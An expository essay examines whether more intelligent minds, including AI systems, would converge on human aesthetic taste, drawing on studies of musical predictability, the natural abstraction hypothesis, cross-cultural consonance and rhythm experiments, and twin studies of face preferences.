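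Tang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on training, but their own comparison only partly supports this. Of 1,000 copies of VGG19 with random weights, 396 also showed a significant negative correlation, and in 18 it was stronger than in the trained network. In the layer-by-layer analysis, the untrained copies averaged 0.23 and none exceeded 0.29, so training improved on something already present in the network's architecture or the photographs. In another network, ResNet50, the trained version reached 0.313 and the best untrained version 0.309. The layer-by-layer model can also give some layers positive weights, so its success shows that the amount of activity helps predict enjoyment, but not that less activity is always better. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that energy use may go along with other properties of a picture, such as its complexity, and that only an experiment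 varying them separately could show that energy use itself matters.

VGG19 doesn't enjoy anything, so if its processing effort on a photograph partly tracks what people enjoy, that is convergence of representation rather than taste. Taste also requires a link from low effort to liking, which Tang and colleagues suggest evolution supplied in humans as a way of saving energy. Biologists would call a preference that comes from how a sensory system is built a sensory bias. A machine could have the same pattern of effort without the link, because it can sort images efficiently without seeking out the ones that are easy to sort.

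Even with such a link, learners would share tastes only if they found the same things easy. Tang and colleagues note that people tend to like typical members of a category, such as average faces, and that similar results hold for colours, animals and cars. They expect a typical member to have the most efficient code. But which members are typical depends on the learner's experience and on the categories it needs. A network trained on satellite photographs would presumably have efficient codes for river deltas and car parks, and less efficient ones for faces. Greater capability would not remove this difference unless it also brought wider experience.

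A blank wall takes the visual system very little effort to process, but nobody finds it the most enjoyable thing to look at. Tang and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's idea that tedium counteracts the pleasure of ease. Liking then follows an inverted U, peaking at intermediate complexity. Compression progress predicts a similar curve for a different reason, which is that learners gain most from patterns that are neither already familiar nor too hard to learn.

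### Surprise and uncertainty in music

Music is convenient for testing the inverted U, because a statistical model can calculate how predictable each note is. If the model gives a note probability *p* just before it sounds, then

surprise = −log₂ *p*

The uncertainty of the moment before the note is the average surprise to be expected over all the notes that might follow:

uncertainty = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

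When two notes are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit and either note brings 1 bit of surprise. When one note has a probability of 15/16 and the other 1/16, the uncertainty falls to about 0.34 bits, but the unlikely note brings 4 bits of surprise.

Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, trained such a model on 903 folk songs and Bach chorale melodies, then asked 43 people to rate 55 melodies of about thirty seconds each. Liking followed an inverted U for both surprise and uncertainty. The fitted curve for surprise peaked more than one standard deviation below the average of the set, so listeners favoured fairly predictable melodies. A straight line, together with differences between listeners, explained 25.3% of the variance in liking, and adding the curve raised this only to 26.3%. Of the 43 listeners, 31 individually showed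 a curve of the expected shape, as did 23 of 27 in a second experiment. Earlier evidence was weaker, and Gold and colleagues cite a review in which only 15 of 57 studies had found an inverted U.

The second experiment also indirectly tests compression progress. Listeners heard 12 melodies seven times each. If they liked melodies they were still learning from, the simple ones should have lost their appeal first, and the peak in liking should have moved towards the more complicated ones. Liking did fall with repetition, but Gold and colleagues found no significant change in the curve. Seven hearings may have been too few for anyone to master the harder melodies, so the result is only weak evidence against the theory.

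Vincent Cheung and colleagues, in *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019), distinguished listeners' expectations before a chord from their reactions to it. They calculated the uncertainty and surprise of 80,000 chords from American pop hits. According to the Max Planck Society's *The science of a billboard hit song* (2019), they used chords from 745 songs and removed the lyrics and melodies so that memories of particular songs would not affect the ratings. Listeners enjoyed a surprising chord when they had confidently expected a different one, and an unsurprising chord when they had been unsure what was coming.

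Gold and colleagues' 2019 experiments had found a similar but statistically borderline interaction. Gold, Pearce and colleagues found it again when they played 50 excerpts to 24 people (*Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, 2023). However, Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés asked two large samples of people which melodies they preferred and found the opposite (*Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*, 2025). Their participants preferred small surprises in melodies with low uncertainty and larger surprises in melodies with high uncertainty. Each team considers its result consistent with the idea that learning is rewarding, but a theory consistent with opposite findings is hard to test. For now, the inverted U has better support than any claim about how surprise and uncertainty combine.

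The rule behind the curve may hold across cultures and even species. PsyPost's *Psychological and neurobiological foundations of musical pleasure illuminated by new research* describes an experiment in which Chinese and American participants heard music unfamiliar to both cultures. Exposure and prediction errors had similar effects on the two groups. *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape* (Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues, 2026) reports that budgerigars stayed longer with moderately complex tone sequences than with simple or random ones, although they stayed longest with silence.

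Listeners differ in what they find moderately complex. *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure* distinguishes expectations that arise quickly from the sound itself from those that people learn through long exposure to a style. A machine could learn the second kind from recordings, but the first may depend on having something like human ears. Training also seems to affect how much complexity people like most, though not consistently. In an experiment described in *Music and awe*, non-musicians liked simple chords most and musicians preferred more complex ones, but in the first of Gold and colleagues' 2019 experiments, people with better listening skills tended to prefer less surprising melodies.

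If a machine had the same inverted U and had learned from every recording ever made, it would probably find most human music too predictable and might prefer music that sounds chaotic to people. For its taste to be closer to ours, it would need roughly a human listener's exposure and memory, and a system can exceed those long before it is superintelligent.

In earlier work, the statistical model that Gold and colleagues used had accounted for up to 83% of the variance in listeners' expectations about pitch. Gold and colleagues still needed human ratings to find out which levels of surprise were pleasant.

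### Natural abstractions

An abstraction throws away most of the information about a thing and keeps what is useful for predicting its effects elsewhere. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives the example of a wheel. An exact description would need more than 10²⁶ numbers to cover its atoms, but a few numbers for its shape and rotation are enough to work out how it affects the rest of a car. If *X* is the full state of the wheel, *f*(*X*) the short summary and *Y* anything sufficiently far away, then roughly

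*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

Once an observer knows the summary, the remaining details add almost nothing to predictions about *Y*. The same summary has to work for many distant things, so it is a property of the wheel and its surroundings rather than of any one question. In a painting, the broad shapes and colours affect what a viewer sees from across the room, but the position of each grain of pigment does not.

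The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many kinds of mind will converge on the same summaries of the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* quotes his prediction that a wide variety of cognitive systems will use "approximately the same high-level abstract objects/concepts to reason about the world". A defender of the hypothesis, replying to that essay, argues that a mind could avoid abstractions by simulating every particle, which would be accurate but take far too much computation. It could also use summaries that don't fit the world, but then its predictions would be wrong. On this view, a mind needs the natural abstractions to reason both accurately and efficiently, so nearly all highly capable systems will use them.

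The hypothesis therefore predicts that concepts converge as capability rises, whereas compression progress predicts that interests diverge above the human level. Both can be true, because a mind can share people's concept of a melody and be bored by every melody they like. AISafety.info reports that very different AI systems seem to develop similar abstractions, increasingly so as they become more capable. It also notes that nobody has data on systems far above human level and that the hypothesis still lacks a good technical definition.

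A weaker alternative, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, appeared in May 2026. It holds that learners arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar environments and pressures, without assuming that the structure of the world alone determines those abstractions. The analogy is to sharks, ichthyosaurs and dolphins, which separately evolved much the same shape because they all had to swim fast. Squid hunt in the same seas, but they have no backbone and evolved a very different body. A shared concept may likewise depend on an unnoticed feature of the learners and disappear when that feature changes.

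Image classifiers mostly agree with people about which photographs show apples, but a tiny change to the pixels, barely visible to a person, can make a classifier confident that an apple is a toaster. Its concept of an apple matches the human one on ordinary photographs but not on pictures chosen to make the two differ. Classifiers that have to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions are much harder to fool, and the changes that do fool them make sense to people. For example, the changes that turn a cloud into a mountain add a dark outline and treat the white parts as snow. Whether a network's concepts of clouds and mountains are human-like thus seems to depend partly on how it takes in images.

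The same could happen with beauty. A system might learn a concept that matches human judgments on every photograph in a test set, then produce something hideous when asked for the most beautiful picture possible. The natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to hope that the concept would still match human judgments when the system searches for such a picture, while the convergent version gives much less. Both predict agreement on ordinary pictures, so tests on those pictures cannot distinguish between them.

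### From concepts to values

Wentworth distinguishes between the things humans care about and human values themselves. He has put the probability that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more. He is less sure that human values are, mainly because they differ so much between distant cultures. AISafety.info considers it unlikely that any specific human conception of value, such as the virtue ethics of ancient Athens, is a natural abstraction, though some of the inputs to human values may be.

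For taste, the inputs would include faces, flowers, symmetry and repeated rhythms, and a value would be the particular way people respond to them. A machine that selects timber for ladders and a cabinetmaker choosing walnut for a table both have to detect the direction of the grain and the position of every knot. Both use the same concepts, but the cabinetmaker loves the swirling grain around a knot, while the machine rejects that plank because it is weak. The natural abstraction hypothesis does not imply that more intelligence would lead the machine to share the cabinetmaker's preference.

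People who call human values a natural abstraction may mean that a learner studying modern humans would form a concept of what they value, because it helps to predict what they do. They may instead mean that any capable mind would form this concept, even if it studied only stars, rocks and weather. The first claim is plausible for beauty, since so much human behaviour, from house prices to holiday photographs, depends on what people find beautiful. The second is much harder to believe, because human taste arose from the details of human bodies, brains and history, and would be difficult to derive from a description of the planet before people existed.

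AI models trained on the internet can be used to test only the weaker claim, because their data is full of human choices. A serious test of the stronger claim would need a learner that had never encountered human choices or anything people had made. If it ranked landscapes roughly as people do, that would be strong evidence for a natural concept of beauty, but not evidence that the learner likes what people like.

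Some people hope that an AI system with a natural concept of human values would adopt those values. Critics instead expect its values to be odd mixtures of the concepts available to it, much as evolution gave humans a mix of motives that no one could have predicted from the concept of reproduction. Optimists reply that developers control an AI system's data far more closely than evolution controlled ours, and that people pick up many of their values from the culture around them. AISafety.info expects natural concepts to be teachable with little data, so it would help if human taste were one.

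### Dependence on the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds converge on the same abstractions because the minds are alike, and hardly at all because of how the world is. If two otherwise identical systems explore the same surroundings, one with a colour camera and the other with a black-and-white one, only the first will develop a concept of blue. Differences in surroundings, memory and goals can have similar effects.

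The essay illustrates how goals affect concepts with a game on a grid of 36 pixels. A player earns points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. If the player's program must be short, it will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". An identical player who earns points for a white border and a black centre will form "outer rim" and "middle square" instead. The essay argues that if the hypothesis applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds think alike.

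Theories in which learning leads to shared taste face a serious problem if concepts depend on a learner's senses and goals. A machine's sensors differ from human eyes and ears, and the machine would also need something like human goals before it developed the concepts that human taste requires. Shared taste would then come mainly from similar motives, and intelligence would contribute little.

The defender who replied to the essay accepts that minds need largely the same environment to converge, but not that they need the same senses or goals. In this account, each environment has a definite set of natural abstractions. A limited mind uses only those that suit its senses and needs, while a highly capable mind uses nearly all of them. Humans cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. The defender says the hypothesis would be refuted if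 generally capable systems with different goals failed to converge. The two players in the pixel game are far too simple to count as such systems.

Another reply changes the game so that both players share one board. Each has to predict the other's moves, so each has a reason to learn the other's concepts. A machine that operates among people is in a similar position. Whatever its goals, it will often need to know what people find beautiful, because that affects what they buy, build and protect. These replies are fairly convincing about shared concepts, but they give no reason to expect tastes to converge.

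## Comparisons of music across cultures

People everywhere have much the same ears and brains but grow up hearing very different music. If human hearing and learning were enough to determine musical taste, listeners in Boston and in an Amazonian village should like the same sounds. Comparisons across cultures can test this. They also help to show how much shared musical taste another kind of mind could converge on, though none of the researchers measured intelligence.

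### What songs have in common

Music seems to exist in every society. In *Universality and diversity in human song*, Mehr, Singh and colleagues (2019) searched a large database of anthropologists' writings and found descriptions of music in 309 of 315 societies, then found documents outside the database that described it in the other six. They also gathered 4,709 descriptions of singing from 60 societies with mostly separate histories. Songs accompanied dancing, infant care, healing, mourning and religious activity more often than expected by chance. Societies differed in how formal, lively or religious their singing was on average, but the variance within a typical society was about six times the variance between societies.

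Mehr and colleagues collected 118 recordings of dance songs, lullabies, healing songs and love songs from 86 societies to test whether songs with the same purpose sound alike. More than 29,000 visitors to a website heard some of the recordings and guessed which of the four types each was. They were right 42.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Dance songs were the easiest to recognise, at 54.4%, and love songs were barely above chance, at 26.2%. Listeners who had never heard traditional music did almost as well as the rest.

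A statistical program did at least as well. It learned from expert descriptions and transcriptions of songs from 29 regions of the world, then classified the songs from a thirtieth. Repeating this for every region gave an accuracy of 50.8%. One clue was that lullabies had slower tempos and weaker accents than dance songs. The program and the human listeners classified songs without rating how much they liked them, so these results are about convergence of knowledge. The listeners had plenty of experience of Western music, and Mehr and colleagues do not know whether people without that experience could do the same.

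The recordings also share some structure. Thirty expert listeners nearly always heard a tonal centre, a note that feels like home and could end the melody. From one note to the next, singers repeated the note or moved by two or three semitones (a semitone is the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano) 73% of the time, and moved by six semitones only 0.2% of the time. Mehr and colleagues found that 86% of pairs of successive notes had lengths in a ratio of 1:1, 2:1 or 3:1.

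People may sing this way because they like the result, but Mehr and colleagues also suggest that small steps take less effort to sing. *Vocal imprecision as a universal constraint on the structure of musical scales* argues from 418 field recordings of solo singers that inaccurate singing limits the scales people use. Singers who often miss a note by half a semitone could hardly sing a scale with notes a quarter of a semitone apart. A synthesiser can play such a scale accurately, so a machine that made music for itself would have one less reason to use human scales. Bertolo, Snarskis and colleagues (2025) have since published a larger collection of recordings in *The Expanded Natural History of Song Discography*, which should allow better tests of these explanations.

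### A people without dance or lullabies

Manvir Singh, one of Mehr's co-authors, later helped document an exception to two of these apparent universals. He and the anthropologist Kim Hill, who lived among the Northern Aché of Paraguay for long periods between 1977 and 2020, report that the Aché neither sing to their infants nor dance. According to Nautilus' *This plaintive song is from a land without lullabies*, the Aché always sing alone, the men mainly about hunting and the women mainly about loved ones who have died.

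The Northern Aché probably once had both practices. Newser's *Universal Human Behaviors Vanish With Cultural Trauma* reports that they split from the Southern Aché in the early 19th century, and that the Southern Aché still dance and sing in groups. Singh and Hill suspect that the northern group lost these customs in the 20th century, when disease and displacement greatly reduced its population.

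The finding contradicts the earlier survey less than it might seem to. Mehr and colleagues found a recorded lullaby in each of 30 regions, but a region contains many societies. Lullabies were also the least documented of the four kinds of song, with 156 descriptions compared with 1,089 for dance songs.

ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) likens dance and infant-directed song to making fire, which people have to invent and learn, rather than to smiling. But in UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren't Universal Human Behaviors*, Singh says people may still have evolved to dance and to respond to lullabies. An Aché baby might settle if somebody sang to it. People could therefore have a liking for a practice that has died out in their society, and a practice can presumably outlast the liking, as when a congregation sings hymns out of duty.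 Whether a practice is universal is therefore weak evidence about whether everybody enjoys it.

### Copying rhythms

Mehr and colleagues relied on experts with Western training to describe and transcribe songs. Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024), in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, avoided this by asking people to copy rhythms. Each participant tapped along to three clicks that repeated in a two-second cycle, with random gaps between them. A computer averaged the taps and played the result back as the next rhythm to copy. Over five rounds, the participant's small errors accumulated and the rhythm drifted towards one the participant found natural.

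A listener who is unsure exactly what she heard will combine it with what she expects. In the simplest version of this idea,

next gap = *w* × (gap heard) + (1 − *w*) × (gap expected)

where *w* is the weight she gives to her hearing, between 0 and 1. Suppose the gap is 620 milliseconds, she expects 500, and *w* is 0.5. Her five copies will be 560, 530, 515, 507.5 and about 504 milliseconds, so by the end only a thirty-second of the original difference is left. Real listeners have several expected rhythms and drift towards one nearby. A listener with perfect hearing and timing would have a *w* of 1 and would copy 620 milliseconds for ever.

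Jacoby and colleagues tested 39 groups in 15 countries, including Bolivian villagers, Bulgarian folk musicians and students in several cities. In every group, the final copies clustered near rhythms whose gaps form ratios of small whole numbers. All the groups had clusters at 1:1:1 (three equal gaps) and 1:1:2.

Other clusters varied with the local music. The 3:3:2 rhythm was strongest among dancers from the village of Sagele in Mali, and it appeared in 46% of the excerpts the team recorded from their repertoire. Traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana favoured 2:2:3. Drummers in Mali had a cluster at 7:2:3, a complicated ratio they recognised from a popular dance piece called Maraka.

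Listening seems to matter more than musical training. Musicians who played Western music had much the same clusters as non-musicians who grew up hearing it. Students and online volunteers from different countries also resembled Americans more than other people from their own countries did, probably because they listened to similar music. Studies that recruit only students and online volunteers will overstate how much people across cultures have in common.

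The experiment cannot show whether the simplest ratios are innate. People may learn them from the music they hear, which may favour them for some other reason, such as the regular way bodies move. Earlier work that Jacoby and colleagues cite found that American and Turkish adults differ in their sensitivity to the 2:2:3 rhythm but infants in the two countries do not, so people may lose some sensitivity to a rhythm they never hear.

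Nobody rated the rhythms for pleasantness, so the similarity between groups is closer to convergence in how people represent rhythm than to convergence in taste. The shared categories could still affect which music survives. When someone learns a song slightly wrong, the next person's expectations tend to correct it if the rhythm is close to a familiar category. Simple rhythms could therefore be common everywhere because they are easy to pass on accurately, even if people liked complicated ones just as much.

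### Why some chords sound rough

Chords are a more direct test of taste, because researchers can ask people how pleasant a chord sounds. Western listeners call some combinations of notes consonant, or smooth, and others dissonant, or harsh, a difference that arises partly in the ear.

A pure tone is a regular vibration at a single frequency. When two pure tones of equal strength sound together, their vibrations add up:

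sin(2π*f*₁*t*) + sin(2π*f*₂*t*) = 2 cos(π(*f*₁ − *f*₂)*t*) × sin(π(*f*₁ + *f*₂)*t*)

The right-hand side describes a single tone, with a frequency midway between the original two, whose loudness rises and falls at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. Tones of 440 and 444 hertz (vibrations per second) produce four of these pulses, called beats, every second.

The basilar membrane, a strip in the inner ear, responds to different frequencies at different places. If two tones are far apart in frequency, each has its own place on the membrane and the listener hears two steady sounds. If they are very close, the listener hears one tone that slowly pulses. In between, the membrane cannot fully separate the tones, and the pulses are too fast to follow one by one. *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* attributes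 roughness to this failure to separate nearby frequencies.

Most musical notes contain many frequencies. A sung note of 200 hertz also has harmonics at 400, 600, 800 and so on. A note of 300 hertz, a perfect fifth higher, has harmonics at 600, 900 and 1,200. Some of these coincide with harmonics of the lower note, and most of the others are far enough away to cause little roughness. If the upper note is instead 283 hertz, six semitones above the lower one (a tritone), its harmonics include about 566 and 849. The 566 beats against the lower note's 600 about 34 times a second, and the 849 beats against its 800 about 49 times a second, so the chord sounds rough.

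A rival theory is that listeners like harmonicity, which is how closely a chord's frequencies resemble the harmonics of a single note. For example, 200 and 300 hertz are both multiples of 100, so notes at those frequencies played together sound a little like one note of 100 hertz. With ordinary instruments, both theories predict that listeners will prefer roughly the same chords.

### Changing the timbre

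The two theories make different predictions if someone alters the timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a guitar playing the same note. Marjieh, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *Timbral effects on consonance disentangle psychoacoustic mechanisms*, did this in 23 online experiments and collected 235,440 judgments from people in the United States and South Korea. In most of the experiments, participants heard two notes together and rated how pleasant they were. The intervals between the notes could take any size, including sizes that no piano can play:

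interval in semitones = 12 log₂(*f*₂ / *f*₁)

An octave doubles the frequency, so it is 12 semitones.

In one experiment, Marjieh and colleagues stretched the spacing of the frequencies inside each note. If *f* is a note's lowest frequency, its *k*th component was at

*f* × γ^(log₂ *k*)

With γ = 2, the *k*th component is at *kf*, which gives the usual harmonics. With γ = 2.1, the second component is at 2.1*f* and the fourth at 4.41*f*. A second note that starts at 2.1*f* has its own second component at 4.41*f*, so the two notes fit together best when they are 12 log₂ 2.1, or about 12.84, semitones apart. If roughness affects liking, people should prefer this stretched octave to a true one when they hear stretched notes, and they did. Liking peaked at 12.78 semitones for the stretched notes and at 12.04 for ordinary ones, whereas the theory of harmonicity predicted no such shift. A smaller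 group of South Koreans showed the same general effect.

Marjieh and colleagues also imitated the sound of the bonang, a set of small Javanese gongs whose frequencies do not form a harmonic series. When Americans heard this imitation together with an ordinary harmonic note, their usual preference for the perfect fifth disappeared, and their ratings peaked at 2.6, 4.8 and 12 semitones. These are close to three notes of the Javanese slendro scale, at roughly 2.4, 4.8 and 12, although most participants had probably heard little or no Javanese music. The scale may have developed partly to suit the instruments, though its other two notes, at 7.2 and 9.6 semitones, did not produce peaks.

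Roughness alone cannot explain which intervals people prefer. When Marjieh and colleagues made the upper harmonics quieter, which should have reduced the differences in roughness between intervals, people's preferences stayed much the same. With pure tones, which have no upper harmonics, people still favoured the fifth and the octave. The best model of these preferences combined a liking for harmonicity, a dislike of fast beats and, unexpectedly, a liking for slow ones. For example, people preferred major sixths tuned slightly above or below the exact ratio of 5:3, and this preference vanished with pure tones.

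In these experiments, the same listeners preferred different intervals when the instrument changed, which shows that human hearing does not inherently favor Western scales. But the participants all came from countries where Western harmony is common, so they could have learned to like harmonicity. Testing this requires people who have heard little harmony.

### Consonance among the Tsimane'

The Tsimane' live in the Bolivian Amazon, and their traditional music has no harmony or group performance. In a 2016 experiment, Josh McDermott and colleagues asked 64 Tsimane' to rate the pleasantness of chords on a four-point scale. They rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant. People in the United States strongly preferred the consonant chords, and residents of a Bolivian town and of the capital, La Paz, had a milder preference for them. A second group of Tsimane' also showed no preference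 between consonant and dissonant harmonies made from recordings of their own songs. *Embodied Responses to Harmony and (Poly)Rhythm* cites the experiment to distinguish hearing a difference from having a preference.

The Tsimane' are unlikely to have misunderstood the task, because in two control tests they preferred laughs to gasps and smooth pairs of tones to rough ones. McDermott and colleagues made a pair smooth by playing one tone to each ear, so that the two hardly mixed, and rough by playing both tones to the same ear.

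The Tsimane' could hear the difference. They listened to a set of harmonics, some of which were mistuned in half of the trials, and said whether they heard one sound or two. They did worse than Americans but much better than chance, and even the top third of performers on a similar task had no preference for consonance. *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians*, which tested when Tsimane' and Western listeners hear two notes as one, suggests that people everywhere may represent musical intervals in similar ways. The Tsimane' thus appear to represent intervals much as Western listeners do, but without the preference for consonance that usually goes with it.

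Their dislike of roughness seems to conflict with their indifference to dissonance, because Marjieh and colleagues found that roughness affects which chords people like. The explanation may be that ordinary dissonant chords are only moderately rough. In a comparison of listeners in Britain and northwest Pakistan, both groups disliked a harsh cluster of neighbouring notes, but only the British preferred the major chord. The Pakistani listeners also associated minor chords with positive feelings and major chords with negative ones, the reverse of the usual Western pattern, perhaps because minor chords are more common in their music.

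*The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* mentions methodological doubts about the 2016 experiment and argues that differences between cultures do not rule out a shared biological basis for consonance. This is a fair point about perception but less persuasive about liking, because a shared biological basis cannot be sufficient for a preference for consonance if a whole group of healthy listeners has no such preference.

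Life among the Tsimane' has since changed, and some villages now have electricity and mobile phones. McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025), in *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, used these changes as a natural experiment. They gave 107 villagers a score based on 16 questions, including ones about schooling, trips to town, phones and how many Christian hymns they knew, then split them into two groups at the median score.

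Villagers with more outside contact had a small preference for consonant intervals, while the team detected no preference in those with less contact. However, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant for either intervals or chords. The difference was significant for single notes with harmonics in or out of tune, a property closely related to consonance. Tsimane' who had moved to a nearby town also preferred consonance, and people in the city of Santa Cruz and in Boston had a much stronger preference for it. By contrast, the two groups of villagers disliked roughness equally.

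This pattern fits the idea that people learn to like consonance by hearing music that uses it. However, the survey could not separate the effect of hearing music from the effects of schooling or trade, and people who move to a town may differ from those who stay. McPherson-McNato and colleagues also point out that as global culture spreads, researchers may find agreement between cultures and mistake it for something universal.

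### What a learner with different ears would share

People with congenital amusia have lifelong difficulty with simple musical tasks. According to *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, one team found that they could not detect harmonicity and had no aversion to ordinary dissonant chords, although they disliked roughness as much as other people did. Another team found that they had a small preference for consonance, which came entirely from roughness. The results conflict, but either way, people with amusia differed from others in both hearing and taste.

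A machine could differ much more. As a rule of thumb, separating two steady frequencies takes at least 1/|*f*₁ − *f*₂| seconds of sound, or about 0.03 seconds for the 566 and 600 hertz in the tritone. A system that analysed longer stretches at a time could detect two steady tones where a person hears roughness. It could still calculate how rough the chord would sound to people, as the models that Marjieh and colleagues used already do, but it would not feel the discomfort itself. Dislike of roughness is the most widely shared musical preference in these experiments, but it depends heavily on the human ear, so a learner that hears differently has little reason to acquire it.

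Harmonicity is more likely to be useful to other listeners. Voices and strings produce harmonics, so detecting them would help any system that has to work out which sounds come from the same source. But the Tsimane' can detect harmonicity, and many of them have no preference for it. If humans can detect it without preferring it, a machine may too.

For rhythm, the important limit is memory rather than hearing. A learner that stores every gap between sounds to the millisecond doesn't need categories such as 1:1:2, but one with limited memory could save space by using them. It would be most likely to share the simplest ratios with people, since those appeared in all 39 groups. Whether it also shared rhythms such as 7:2:3 would depend on what it had heard.

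An AI model trained on recordings from the internet would learn from much the same globalised music that the students and online volunteers in Jacoby and colleagues' experiment had heard. It would probably learn to predict consonant chords and familiar rhythms, as those listeners do. Growing up with a kind of music also seems to make people like it, but a machine might only learn to predict it.

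## Comparisons of visual taste across cultures and individuals

Some villagers in the Bolivian Amazon don't share the preference for consonant chords that many people in Boston have. In visual taste, even two students in the same city often like different paintings, and identical twins differ over which faces are attractive. A more intelligent mind could converge on human taste only to the extent that humans share the same taste.

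### Separating private taste from inconsistency

To tell settled dislikes from careless answers, researchers ask people to rate the same items twice. Hönekopp's method then treats every rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's generosity + picture's general appeal + rater's own liking for that picture + error

Let *S* be the variance of general appeal (shared taste), *P* the variance of people's own likings (private taste) and *E* the variance of the errors. Then

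private share = *P* / (*P* + *S*)

Two correlations are enough for a rough estimate of the shared proportion. Two people's ratings share only the pictures' general appeal, so they correlate at about *S* / (*S* + *P* + *E*). One person's ratings in two sessions also share that person's own tastes, so they correlate at about (*S* + *P*) / (*S* + *P* + *E*). Dividing the first correlation by the second cancels the error and leaves *S* / (*S* + *P*), the shared proportion.

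*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* had 95 women in Vienna rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces twice, a week apart. For the paintings, two different women's ratings correlated at about 0.2, while a woman's own ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.71. The shared proportion was therefore about 28% (0.2 / 0.71). The full analysis, which included only women told to follow their own taste, put the private share at 74% for paintings and 36% for faces.

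These figures leave out differences in how high each woman's ratings are on average. A woman who gives everything high marks may use the scale loosely, or she may enjoy pictures more than other people do. If these differences count as taste, the private shares rise to 79% and 44%. In Hönekopp's 2006 study of women judging men's faces, the two figures were 37% and 53%, which fits his general finding that private and shared taste contribute about equally to judgments of faces.

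These percentages could change with different items or participants. Hönekopp warned that a set of very similar items can exaggerate private taste, because the items differ little in general appeal. The Vienna team deliberately chose varied paintings and faces for this reason. It had no good way to test whether its percentages differed significantly, though the gap between paintings and faces is large. It also tested only young women without expertise in art.

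### Agreement about nature and about art

Edward Vessel and his colleagues asked people to rate pictures of faces, landscapes, architecture and artworks, and in another task to press keys rapidly to keep their favourites on the screen (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, *Beautiful nature*, 2018). Pressing keys takes effort, so it reflects the kind of liking that guides action more closely than a rating does. In both tasks people agreed most about faces, then about landscapes, and very little about architecture or art.

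Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) report in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* that people were about equally consistent with themselves for every kind of image, so inconsistency does not explain why they agree with each other more about some kinds than others. Squaring the mean-minus-one correlations from Bruder and colleagues suggests that other people's average ratings account for roughly 72% of the variance in one person's ratings of faces, 36% for landscapes and 10% for artworks.

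Vessel suggests that people agree about faces and landscapes because judgments of them are more likely to affect daily decisions. If he is right, people agree most about beauty where they have similar practical interests. That is a reason to doubt that intelligence would produce the same agreement, since a machine doesn't need to find a partner or a valley with fresh water. According to Skov and Nadal, neuroscientists now treat an aesthetic evaluation as an estimate of how rewarding an object will be, given a person's bodily state and current plans. A mind with different needs could make such estimates accurately and still reach different judgments.

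Viewers may also disagree about art because they see different things in it. The Vienna researchers imagine a Jackson Pollock painting that reminds one viewer of an untidy desk and another of an untidy way of life. In *Warm, lively, rough?*, people rated reproductions of artworks on scales that critics commonly use and did not agree on most of the scales. They did agree on which works were warm or cold, happy or sad, and heavy or light.

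Some features still please many viewers. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* describes statistical models that used visual features to predict how beautiful viewers found a film from moment to moment. Models trained on some viewers' ratings could predict other viewers' ratings, though less well for *Loving Vincent*, an animated film in the style of Van Gogh, than for the documentary *Home*.

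### Guessing what other people like

Half of the women in Vienna were instead told to ignore their own taste and rate each picture as they thought people in general would. This tests how well people have learned what other people like.

For faces, the guessers' average ratings correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who followed their own taste. For abstract paintings, the correlation was only 0.64. Noise explains little of that difference, because each group's averages had a reliability of 0.92. The guessers had a fairly stable but partly wrong collective idea of which paintings people like. They also expected higher ratings than the own-taste group gave, with an average of 3.89 for paintings compared with 3.18.

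A system that learned about taste from what people say is popular could therefore misjudge what they enjoy, at least for abstract art. It would do better to study what individuals choose.

### What twins disagree about

In 2015 Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues studied twins to find out where individual taste in faces comes from. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports that they developed a test with more than 35,000 online volunteers, then asked 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins to rate 200 faces. They estimated that a person's preferences agree about 50% with other people's.

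Identical twins have almost all their genes in common, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genetic variation between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra similarity between identical twins points to genes. In the simplest version,

heritability = 2 × (*r* for identical twins − *r* for non-identical twins)

Correlations of 0.36 and 0.18, for example, would give a heritability of 36%. Germine and colleagues estimated the heritability of individual face preferences at 22%. They attributed most of the remaining differences to experiences that even twins in one family do not share, which might include friendships, faces seen in the media or a first boyfriend or girlfriend.

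Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed the data and argued that this kind of measure reflects how closely each twin's ratings match the group average, which they call taste-typicality. Similar typicality scores are not evidence of similar preferences. Two sisters can be equally untypical and still disagree, for example if one loves narrow faces that most people find plain and the other loves round ones.

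Bignardi and colleagues therefore also correlated the twins' ratings with each other. Averaged over faces, scenes and abstract images, the correlation was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for non-identical twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Genes thus have a small influence on which pictures a person prefers. They have more influence on how typical a person's taste is, explaining 36% of the variation for scenes and 33% for faces. Bignardi and colleagues found no genetic influence on typicality for abstract images, but the twins' shared surroundings explained 29% of the variation.

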